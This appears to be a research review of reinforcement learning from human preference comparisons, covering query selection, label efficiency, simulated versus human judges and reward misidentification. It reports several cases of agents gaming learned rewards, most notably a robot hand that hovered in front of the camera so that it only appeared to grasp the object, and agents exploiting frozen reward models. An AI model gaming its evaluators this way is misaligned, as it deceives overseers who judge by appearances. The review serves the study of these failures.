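When all the labels were collected at the start, the agent in *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it and its opponent repeated the same rally endlessly. An untrained agent often misses the ball and almost never wins a point, so the labels on its clips probably produced a learned reward that penalised misses but did not favour scoring. Once the agent stopped missing, it had nothing left to gain under that reward. If labelling had continued, the judge could have compared part of the rally with a clip in which the agent won a point, and the learned reward would have started to favour scoring.

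Comparing single steps instead of longer clips also made a large difference. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The simulated judge is a program that judges one step as reliably as sixty, so the difficulty people have interpreting a single frame can't explain this result.

One likely reason is that a label comparing two robot clips covers between 30 and 120 situations, rather than the two covered by a label on single steps. Another is that when a judge never makes mistakes, its comparisons of single steps show only which is better, while its comparisons of longer clips also give some information about how much better one step is than another.

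In the last ablation, the judge reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict the totals by minimising the squared error. This is the test in which comparisons worked much better on the robots, probably because the scale of the totals varied so much. To see how scale can matter, suppose three clips have totals of 1, 2 and 100, and two networks predict them as follows. (The comparison loss adds up all three pairs and leaves out the allowance for random answers.)

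| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Squared error | Comparison loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 1 | 2 | 100 | | |
| First network | 1.5 | 1.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Second network | 1 | 2 | 98 | 4 | 0.31 |

The first network has the smaller squared error, although it doesn't distinguish clip 1 from clip 2. If the agent is producing clips like these two, the first network provides no signal for improving. The second network is slightly wrong about clip 3, which is far better than the others. Squared error penalises this mistake heavily, but the comparison loss hardly depends on it, because both networks rank clip 3 first with near certainty.

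The results on the games fit this explanation. The researchers limited each game reward to between −1 and 1, so the network effectively had to predict only the reward's sign. Training on exact totals and training on comparisons still gave significantly different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better.

The experiment shows that fitting totals by squared error wastes much of the information in them. It doesn't show that a total contains less information than a comparison, because comparing every pair of 700 exact totals gives 244,650 error-free comparisons.

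### Choosing the next question

The 2017 algorithm asks about the pairs on which its three networks disagree most. A more principled measure is expected information gain, the mutual information between the answer and the reward function. If several reward functions are equally plausible, and each predicts some probability that the judge will choose clip A, then

information gain = *h*(average prediction) − average of *h*(prediction)

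where *h* is the binary entropy in bits. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is. The second measures how uncertain it would still be if we knew the reward function, because the judge sometimes errs. The difference is what the answer should reveal about the reward function.

Treating the three networks as three equally plausible reward functions gives these values:

| Predicted chance that the judge picks A | Variance | Information gain |
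|---|---|---|
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| 70%, 50%, 30% | 0.027 | 0.08 bits |
| 99%, 99%, 70% | 0.019 | 0.14 bits |

Both measures rank the first pair highest and the second lowest, but they order the other two differently. The variance is higher for the 70–50–30 pair, yet every answer is fairly likely under all three networks. For the last pair, an answer of B would be strong evidence for the third network, because the other two give B a probability of only 1%.

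Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, also call ensemble disagreement a crude approximation of information gain. They train one network and estimate its uncertainty from how sharply the loss rises as the weights in its last layer change. Their program gives equal weight to uncertain comparisons and to comparisons between strong candidates. Averaged over five runs on a standard two-variable test function, its final error was 44% lower than that of an older Bayesian method. But that test involves no agent acting over many steps, so the result is weak evidence of how the program would perform on robots or games.

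A question can reveal a lot about the reward and still be useless for choosing a policy. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food in a small grid and has time for only four steps. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry, neither reaches the pear, and they differ only in whether the robot gets the apple or the corn. To learn the whole reward function, a program would ask about all four foods, but to find the best route it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

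Their method keeps a set of policies that might be best, each of them trained on a reward function that is plausible given the answers so far. It finds the two policies π₁ and π₂ whose difference in total reward *G* is most uncertain, and asks the question that maximises

I(*G*(π₁) − *G*(π₂); answer)

Lindner and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The simulated judge rated single clips here instead of comparing them. After 20 questions, the resulting policies fell short of the best possible total reward by these amounts:

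| How the program chose questions | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most information about the difference between policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions to learn about the reward in general worked no better than choosing them at random. The successful method asked about the start of the corridor first and then about later parts as its policies improved, while the others spread their questions over the whole corridor.

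The advantage was smaller on standard robot tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons. The method learned faster on average, and clearly faster on Hopper, but it did worse than asking random questions on HalfCheetah. It also took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20, because it has to train several policies. At the 2017 price of human labels, the money saved by needing a few hundred fewer may not cover the extra computing.

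A program can also decide not to ask at all. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) presents an algorithm that draws pairs of plausible reward functions at random and calculates the difference in reward between two attempts under each function. It asks the judge to compare the attempts only if, on average, the two functions in a pair give sufficiently different results. Suppose the reward is height times an unknown weight, and two randomly drawn weights differ by 0.2 on average. If the heights add up to 14 in one attempt and 10 in the other, the results differ by an average of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If the totals are 10.5 and 10, they differ by only 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would ask only about the first pair of attempts.

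Wu and Sun also recommend comparing an attempt by the newest policy with one by an older policy. The 2017 algorithm draws both clips from the same policy, and these clips become more alike as the policy's behavior becomes more fixed. Wu and Sun's results are proofs about simplified environments, not training runs.

### Training with fewer labels

PEBBLE, a method that Lee and colleagues published in 2021, saves labels by making parts of the process other than the choice of questions more efficient. According to Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, it has two main parts. Before any labelling, the agent explores in search of unfamiliar situations, so the first clips show more than random movement. Whenever the learned reward changes, PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, so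 the agent can keep learning from old attempts.

B-Pref, a benchmark from the same year, gave researchers a common set of tasks and six kinds of simulated judge. One never makes mistakes. Of the other five, one makes mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, one gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate, one skips pairs in which both clips are poor, one fails to distinguish clips with nearly equal totals, and one gives more weight to the end of a clip.

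Metcalf and colleagues also trained the reward network to predict the next situation from the current situation and action. This task requires no labels, so the network can train on everything the agent has done. Only its last layer has to be learned from comparisons alone. The table compares two versions of the task with PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net, a 2022 method that takes the policy's performance into account when updating the reward. A score of 1 means that the agent earned as much during training as one trained on the true reward. Each score is an average of 10 runs with a judge that never makes mistakes.

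| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | Prediction, version 1 | Prediction, version 2 | Meta-Reward-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Metcalf and colleagues write that their method does as well on these tasks with 50 labels as existing methods do with 500. By the measure in the table, this is true of PEBBLE only for the Quadruped. On the other two tasks, training with the prediction exercise and 50 labels does somewhat worse than PEBBLE with 500 labels, but far better than PEBBLE with 50.

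The number of labels that is enough for one task may be far too small for another. On Sweep Into, in which a robot arm pushes an object into a hole, PEBBLE scored 0.28 with 10,000 labels, and the best method scored 0.48. One version of the prediction exercise failed completely on such arm tasks because successive situations look so similar that the network learned to represent them all in the same way.

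PEBBLE is still a common starting point. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds on it by taking a rough reward, such as one extracted from 50 demonstrations, and using comparisons to learn only the correction. *SENIOR* (2025) adds new ways of choosing questions and exploring to PEBBLE and Meta-Reward-Net, and tests them on six simulated robot-arm tasks and four on a physical robot. *PB$^2$* (2025) uses a population of agents to widen the range of behaviour the judge can compare, and works with only 4 to 20 comparisons in small navigation tasks.

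More labels don't always help. *PAWS* (2026) includes results for DPPO, an older method that trains the policy directly on preferences without a learned reward. Across ten robot-arm tasks, DPPO succeeded in an average of 12.7% of attempts with 50 labels and 13.7% with 500, so something other than the number of labels must have limited its performance. Studies in this area use anywhere from 4 to 10,000 comparisons, on different tasks and against different baselines, so the published results don't identify a single most efficient method.

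### Accurate rewards that train bad behaviour

A learned reward can predict nearly all of a judge's answers and still train an agent that fails. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this on three simulated robot-arm tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. A simulated judge labelled 52,326 pairs of attempts before training began, and the agent then trained on the learned reward without new labels.

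| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the policy trained on the true reward, so the agents' failures weren't caused by reinforcement learning failing to find good behaviour. In the reaching task, the failing policy earned 45.0 points of learned reward, while the policy trained on the true reward would have earned 3.4.

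The feeding robot shows how this happens. In almost all of the labelled attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. A reward that falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth fits those attempts, but so does one that rises as the spoon moves further back. When the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, both rewards are −10. When it is 10 cm behind the mouth, the first is still −10, but the second is +10. No labelled pair distinguished between the two rewards, and the agent learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

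In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. High speed had been slightly more common in good attempts than in bad ones, so the learned reward included a small bonus for it. The arm spun much faster than in any labelled attempt, which made the bonus large.

The 52,326 training labels may describe only 324 attempts, all by an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise. Tien and colleagues made their 1,770 test pairs by pairing 60 attempts with one another, and 324 attempts paired the same way would form exactly 52,326 pairs. The 2017 algorithm nearly matched true-reward training on its own version of Reacher with 700 labels. The two versions differ in several ways, but one obvious reason for the better result is that the 2017 judge also saw what the agent did after it had started to exploit the learned reward.

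Tien and colleagues varied other features of the set-up to see what made the problem worse:

- In the reaching task, irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds hurt almost in proportion to their number, and removing them all improved performance drastically.
- When the judge erred as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, accuracy on new pairs stayed at least as high as with a perfect judge, but the policies were far worse.
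- When the inputs left out the food on the spoon, the agent with a learned reward succeeded in 4% of feeding attempts. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% with the same inputs.
- Giving the reward network more capacity did not reliably help, and neither did a penalty for straying from the labelled behaviour, which the agent learned to exploit as well.

In theory, a judge's mistakes reveal how far apart two clips are, but the theory assumes unlimited comparisons of every kind of behaviour. In these experiments, the labels covered a narrow range of attempts, and the mistakes made it harder to tell relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. This could explain why the result on errors seems to contradict the theory.

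Accuracy is a poor guide to the results of training because training changes how often each kind of behaviour occurs. *CriticHack* (2026) uses a formula for the best policy when training penalises departures from the original one. The formula multiplies the original probability of each outcome by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 1% of attempts end in a failure that the learned reward mistakenly scores 5 points above everything else. With β = 1, the weight of these failures grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so they make up 60% of attempts after training. They would have had little effect on accuracy measured on the original behaviour.

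Robot reward models trained mainly on successful behaviour have a similar weakness. *Position* (2026), which argues that such models need examples of bad behaviour, found that they give too much weight to signs of progress that merely accompany success. On tasks that involve using a tool, the models' rankings of attempts matched people's only 52% to 62% of the time.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for policy gradient methods, a reward can also rank everything correctly and still be hard to learn from. Suppose an agent produces each of two outcomes half the time, and the learned reward rates the better one 0.001 higher. The gradient towards the better outcome is then a thousand times smaller than it would be with a gap of 1. A less accurate reward would train the agent faster if it separated these two outcomes clearly and misranked only two that the agent rarely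 produces. Rescaling the rewards, as the 2017 algorithm does, helps if all the gaps are too small, but not if a few extreme outcomes account for most of the spread.

Later work tries to supply the missing information. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same failure in agents that learn from a fixed set of labels. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds the judge's reason to each label. For the feeding robot, a reason such as "the spoon is closer to the mouth" would be evidence against rewarding the robot for moving the spoon further back.

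### What a simulated judge leaves out

All these experiments require a reward function that someone has already written, but the method is meant for tasks that don't have one. Because the simulated judge's preferences fit a reward function by construction, the experiments can't test what happens when preferences form cycles, depend on earlier events or involve conflicting aims. If the learned reward can also represent the true one, the only remaining difficulties are limited data and imperfect training.

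Unlike a person, the judge also reads the simulator's numbers directly, so it can tell two clips apart when their total rewards differ by a thousandth of a point. *SENIOR* describes results with such a judge as an upper limit on performance. That is reasonable with respect to the judge's accuracy, but a person can also convey things the written reward leaves out, such as progress towards passing a car in *Enduro*.

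Simulated judges make simpler mistakes than people do. In *PB$^2$*, the judge answers at random when two total rewards differ by less than a fixed share of the larger one, and is otherwise always right. With a threshold of 10%, it would guess between totals of 10 and 9.5 but always choose correctly between 10 and 8. Real judges may tire, misunderstand the task or all be misled by the same camera angle. Collecting more labels doesn't correct an error that everyone makes. People also may not judge by total reward, which is why *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* fits their answers with more than one model of preference.

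Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) write in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most preference research in robotics still uses a program as the judge because human labels are expensive. Such research involves people only in small demonstrations, they write, and a judge without noise can make it harder to learn people's true preferences.

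## Training experiments with human judges

Christiano and colleagues also ran their algorithm with people answering the comparisons, on the same eight robot tasks and seven games. Contractors new to the tasks did most of the judging, but one of the authors judged Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. The judges answered 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time.

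Each task had only one run with human labels, and reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs with identical settings, so a difference on a single task may be luck. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the labelling schedule.

On the robot tasks, 700 human labels did about as well as 350 to 700 simulated ones. In the games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. The researchers suggest that human labels were less effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other when labelling the same run, and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. Better scheduling could fix the uneven rates, even if the contractors' judgments were no more accurate.

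Three tasks did not fit this pattern. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the agent trained on human labels did much better than the one trained on simulated labels. The researchers had asked the judges to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which apparently guided the agent towards walking. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

Agents trained on human labels also outperformed agents trained on the game score in *Enduro*, where people credit attempts to pass a car, but that advantage may depend on the learning algorithm. Ibarz and colleagues later used deep Q-learning with simulated labels and no demonstrations, and their agents scored 1,400 to 1,600 in *Enduro*, compared with 0 for the 2017 agents trained on simulated labels. Rewarding attempts to pass matters less when an algorithm explores well enough to pass some cars without that reward.

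In *Qbert*, the player hops around a pyramid, changing the colour of its blocks. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, although an agent trained on simulated labels eventually performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The researchers suspect that short clips from this game are confusing to watch.

### How far the instructions already specified the task

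The contractors didn't have to work out what the agent should do, because the researchers gave them written guidance for every task. In shortened form, some of it reads:

| Task | What the judge should prefer |
|---|---|
| Cheetah | Moving to the right as fast as possible |
| Hopper | Moving to the right; if the clips are roughly tied, the higher body |
| Ant | Standing upright, or failing that a higher body; then speed to the right |
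| *Pong* | Getting the ball past the opponent, and not letting it past your own paddle |
| *Seaquest* | Shooting fish and submarines and collecting divers, without running out of air or being hit |

For the robot tasks, these instructions are close to reward functions written in words. The one for Cheetah could be written as a single line of code that outputs the robot's rightward speed. In effect, the researchers wrote down the task, and the contractors conveyed it to the agent through 700 answers. The robot experiments show that people can convey a task that someone has already specified, which is easier than conveying one that nobody has put into words.

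A reward function for Hopper needs a number for how much height is worth compared with speed. The judges' instructions give only an order of priority, so the judges determined the relative weight themselves when they decided which clips were "roughly tied".

In the games, the contractors added much more to the written instructions. The text could be short because they could recognise what was on the screen and had some experience of the game. "Shoot enemy ships" is a complete instruction for someone who can recognise a ship, but a program that sees only the screen would first have to find the ships among the pixels. The contractors also had to play each game for five minutes before they started, since short clips often don't show what a game is about.

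In the Ant experiment, the judges put uprightness first because the researchers told them to, and a designer could also have given it more weight in the written reward. The experiment compared a specification in words with one in code, and the one in words happened to be better. It doesn't show that the judges knew something about walking that a formula couldn't express.

### Three behaviours without a reward function

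Christiano and colleagues also taught three behaviours for which the benchmarks supply no reward, with the same settings as before.

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | 900, in less than an hour | Flips consistently, lands upright and repeats |
| Half-Cheetah runs on one leg | 800, in less than an hour | Moves forward on one leg |
| The *Enduro* car keeps level with traffic | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of an attempt, but changes in the background confuse it |

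The *Enduro* agent learned from 4 million frames of play.

The authors judged all three behaviours themselves, although contractors may have worked on keeping level in *Enduro* at some point, since their instructions include an entry for it. People who know the algorithm can notice what the agent is missing and judge accordingly, so these runs don't test whether an untrained judge could teach a new behaviour. The evidence for success is a set of videos, without success rates or a count of failed attempts.

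The paper says it is unclear how to write a reward function for these behaviours, but OpenAI's announcement includes a handwritten one for the backflip. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that writing the reward took longer than judging clips and produced a worse-looking flip. The times, two hours for writing and less than one for judging, come from a single attempt at each and leave out the work of building the labelling system. Anyone can now copy the handwritten reward and train a Hopper to backflip without a human judge. The researchers report no attempt to write a reward for the other two behaviours, so the two methods can't be compared on them.

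Their estimate for one Atari game is $36 for labour, at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and $25 for computing. The labour cost depends on how fast the judge works. Ibarz and colleagues assumed 750 labels an hour, so their full set of 6,800 labels would take nine hours and cost $66 at the same wage. Neither figure includes the researchers' time for writing instructions and organising the contractors. For the backflip, the judges were researchers, whose time costs far more than the minimum wage.

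### The hand that only appeared to grasp

One of OpenAI's robots was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the judge to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier to estimate depth.

A judge can only respond to what the picture shows. If a real grasp and a hand hovering in front of the object produce the same picture, an honest judge rates them as equal, and the learned reward fits those ratings best when it is the same for both. Hovering is easier, so the agent is likely to find it first, and grasping the object would then earn it no additional reward.

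None of the algorithm's safeguards against error help here. The allowance for random answers assumes mistakes that favour either clip equally often, but this mistake always favours the hovering hand.

The white lines worked because someone had already discovered the trick and knew that the judges couldn't see depth. A second camera might have prevented the trick from the start. A written reward that checked whether the object had left the table might have too, since a program can read positions that a judge can't see in the picture. For tasks whose success depends on something the judge can't see, such as contact or force, a few measured quantities may specify the goal better than any number of comparisons.

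### Adding demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues identified two weaknesses in learning from comparisons alone. A human judge supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour, and can choose only among behaviors the agent already shows. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that acts at random almost never achieves anything, so its clips show little useful behavior for the judge to prefer.

The researchers addressed this problem by starting with demonstrations. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine attempts at each of nine Atari games, or 12 to 84 minutes of play per game. The agent first learned to imitate the expert. The judge then compared clips of the agent's play, and training continued with a learned reward, as in the 2017 method. In some runs, the program also paired each early clip with one from the demonstrations and marked the expert's as better, which added 1,000 labels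 that the judge didn't have to provide.

Most runs used a simulated judge, with between 1,133 and 6,800 labels. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in every game except *Private Eye*, and in six games they did so even with the fewest labels. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In *Qbert*, 1,133 labels with demonstrations trained a better agent than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and a single recorded attempt often provided much of the benefit. They made results worse in *Enduro*, where the expert played poorly.

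The scores below are for agents trained with demonstrations, automatic labels and the full set of simulated labels. The last column gives the scores for the same learning algorithm trained with the same demonstrations and the true game reward.

| Game | Expert's average | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeamRider* | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| *Enduro* | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
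| *Hero* | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Qbert* | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward was better than the true one in *Pong* and *Private Eye* and worse in the other seven games. One reason it did worse is that even error-free answers only rank the clips, so a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The network can learn the difference between 11 and 100 only if clips worth those amounts are compared with each other. In *Seaquest*, the network did not learn from the labels how much more the agent earns by bringing a full load of divers to the surface than by shooting enemies.

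### Exploiting a frozen reward

Ibarz and colleagues then froze the learned rewards from their most successful runs and used each to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its reward was good from the first step, and it did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In those three games, its learned reward kept rising while its game score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the reward network scored too highly.

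The original agents had trained on earlier versions of the same networks without lasting harm, because new labels kept correcting the reward. Their scores sometimes dropped until a correction took effect, especially when labels were noisy. A reward learned from comparisons is therefore less reusable than its final accuracy suggests, because the first agent relied partly on the judge's ongoing corrections. Hand-written rewards also have loopholes, which the designer has to notice and fix in the code.

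### Human labels in the demonstration experiments

In some of the runs that used demonstrations, contractors without experience in reinforcement learning replaced the simulated judge. Human labels were better than simulated ones only in *BeamRider*. The two did about equally well in most games, and human labels were clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Random mistakes explain part of the deficit. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the simulated labels at the rate they had found in the human ones, most games hardly suffered, but *Montezuma's Revenge* suffered badly. The rest seems to come from judges who tried to help:

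- In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the judge penalised dying, which the game's score does not. The agent became passive.
- In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.
- In games that need a lot of exploration, the judge preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising. The agent got stuck repeating those movements.

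The 2017 guide for *Breakout* mentions hitting the ball before it mentions breaking the blocks. If these contractors worked from the same text, its wording may have caused their priorities in that game. The guide for *Pong*, however, mentions only winning and losing points.

Giving credit for progress helped in *Enduro* and on Ant but did harm in these games. Credit for an intermediate step is safe if the agent can collect it only on the way to the goal. In *Enduro*, the agent must draw level with a car before passing it and gains little from drawing level repeatedly. A hit in *Breakout* earns credit every time, whether or not it helps the agent reach the goal. The judge of a short clip can't see whether the agent will repeat the step forever, so even a well-meaning judge can make this error.

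Human judges also missed small differences. In *Qbert*, they didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in their labels, so the learned reward was imprecise over 25 steps, though it agreed well with the game's score over 1,000 steps.

### When people write rewards and goals

People who write reward functions also make mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on self-driving cars. In all eight cases where the design process was described, researchers had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten publications fully described the reward, the discount factor, the rule for ending an attempt and the length of a time step.

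In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts designing rewards by trial and error in a controlled study. An exact reward is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and Booth and colleagues explain that designers usually replace it with one that is easier to learn from. The experts tended to overfit the reward to the training set-up they were using. They also tended to score each action by how good they thought it was in a given situation. An agent maximises the sum of those scores, so the reward can define the wrong task even if each score is sensible.

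Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot 1 point for every step it spends at the customer's door, nothing for a step in the street, and 10 points for handing over the parcel, which ends the attempt. Each score looks reasonable next to the others, but the robot can collect 100 points by waiting at the door for 100 steps, so it never hands over the parcel.

Comparing clips gives some protection, because the judge sees several steps together. If people prefer a delivery to 25 steps of waiting, the fitted reward must be higher for the delivery than for all 25 steps combined. Waiting for 100 steps could still have a higher total reward than the delivery, until judges see clips of the agent waiting and prefer other clips.

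In *Goals vs. Rewards*, by Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), fifteen people without expertise in AI watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car, and specified each behaviour as both a goal and a reward. For the goal, they listed the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking an action while a fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. A program then worked out the best behaviour under each reward and compared it with the video.

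| | Goals | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, main study | 18% | 47% |
| Correct, with animations showing which facts stop being true | 73% | 67% |
| Correct, with scores for facts alone (suitcase task only) | 67% | 67% |
| Average time, main study | 82 seconds | 149 seconds |
| Average workload, main study (0 to 20) | 9.4 | 12.7 |

The low score for goals came mostly from one misunderstanding. Participants listed facts that were true only for a while, such as the robot holding the suitcase, which it had put down by the end. Including such a fact makes a goal impossible to reach, but in a reward it may just add a few points for a necessary step. When animations showed which facts had stopped being true, the difference between goals and rewards disappeared. Only five people took part in that version, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Most participants found goals easier,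 even though they got rewards right at least as often in the main study.

More than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong, even though the tasks had only six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. Another 9% allowed the behaviour in the video but also allowed other behaviours. A contractor could answer 30 to 50 comparisons in the 149 seconds it took to specify a reward. Nobody knows whether comparisons would have worked better, because neither this study nor the one with experts had anyone specify the same task with comparisons.

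Comparisons can also help the person who writes a reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a written reward agrees with someone's preferences between different patterns of behaviour. A designer could use it to detect the delivery robot's error before training. The measure depends on the same judgements as preference learning, so it can mislead the designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person wants.

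### Recent robot experiments with people

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected reasons as well as choices from a human judge. The task was to drive a simulated vehicle across rough ground to a goal without hitting obstacles. The judge compared 350 pairs of drives, each pair with the same start, goal and obstacles, and ticked reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons, so its internal representation of a drive had to include the features that the reasons referred to.

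The agent trained on a written reward plus a small multiple of the learned one. With the written reward alone, it reached the goal in 67.5% of attempts. The table shows the results with the learned reward at two weights. The penalty discourages large rewards and abrupt changes between steps. In the blind test, three people chose between two drives at a time without knowing which policy had produced each one.

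| Learned reward fitted to | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Chosen in blind test, 0.1 | Chosen in blind test, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Choices, with penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with penalty | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

The judge's choices alone didn't improve the success rate. Adding reasons did, but so did the penalty, which requires nothing from the judge. With the penalty, adding reasons raised the success rate at one weight, lowered it at the other, and made almost no difference in the blind test. Because the results come from a few scenes and training runs, small differences are weak evidence. The results don't yet justify the extra effort of giving reasons, at least when the inputs already include the distance to obstacles.

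In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a physical robot arm using comparisons taken from human corrections. When the arm was about to do something wrong, a person took over with a hand controller, and the program recorded the person's action as better than the one the policy had proposed. The program then adjusted the policy directly, without fitting a reward to these comparisons, to move its actions towards the preferred one and away from the rejected one. The adjustment became weaker as the estimated future reward of the policy's action approached that of the person's.

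A separate program checked the camera images and gave a reward of 1 when the task was complete. After training, the arm worked without help and succeeded in 100% of attempts at pressing a bell, 70% at pushing a ball and 68% at moving a sandbag. The best of the five other methods reached 100%, 46% and 66%. Without the part of training that used the success reward, success on the bell fell from 100% to 34%. The corrections showed the arm how to approach the bell from above without knocking it over, but they did not work well as a replacement for a signal that it had rung.

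Treating a correction as a comparison also made the method more tolerant of rough guidance. In one test with the sandbag, the person only steered the arm away from danger instead of towards the right path. The method's success rate fell from 68% to 52%, while the rate for a method that partly imitates the person's actions fell from 66% to 30%. A clumsy correction is still better than what the robot was about to do, even when it isn't worth copying. But the person needs enough skill to steer the arm, which judging a video doesn't require. The training also began with a few expert demonstrations.

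Even some research on how people's tastes differ uses simulated judges. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) group users with similar tastes so that a manufacturer of products such as powered exoskeletons needs to validate only a few policies. In each experiment, all 30 users are programs that rate clips as good or bad by weighting three measures, such as stability and energy use. The researchers leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

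## Measurements of how people compare and score

Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring, which was an observation from their own project rather than an experimental result. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) had already tested a similar idea in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using simpler material than video clips.

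### Seven tasks, compared and scored

One study used seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to either compare the items or score them. In one task, workers saw circles inside boxes. Those who scored estimated the share of the box that each circle filled, and those who compared picked the bigger of two circles.

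To compare the two groups, the researchers turned the scores into comparisons. They took a worker's scores for two consecutive items and checked whether the item with the larger true value got the higher score, counting equal scores as half an error. Two tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating images for a search query, have no right answer, so their "error" is how often workers disagreed with each other.

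*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) reported the seven experiments again but changed several figures, without giving a reason alongside the table. The times below come from the 2015 version and are medians for a whole task.

| Task | Error in 2014, comparing / scoring | Error in 2015, comparing / scoring | Seconds, comparing / scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
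| Areas of circles | 6% / 18% | 6% / 17% | 98 / 181 |
| Ages from photographs | 13% / 17% | 13% / 17% | 31 / 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17% / 46% | 17% / 20% | 84 / 144 |
| Misspelled words | 40% / 46% | 40% / 42% | 316 / 525 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% / 31% | 20% / 29% | 66 / 134 |
| Taglines | 29% / 31% | 44% / 42% | 251 / 342 |
| Images for a search query | 22% / 27% | 31% / 35% | 105 / 185 |

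In the 2014 version, comparing does better than scoring on every task, with by far the largest advantage on city distances. In the later version, that advantage shrinks from 29 points to 3, and comparing does slightly worse than scoring on taglines.

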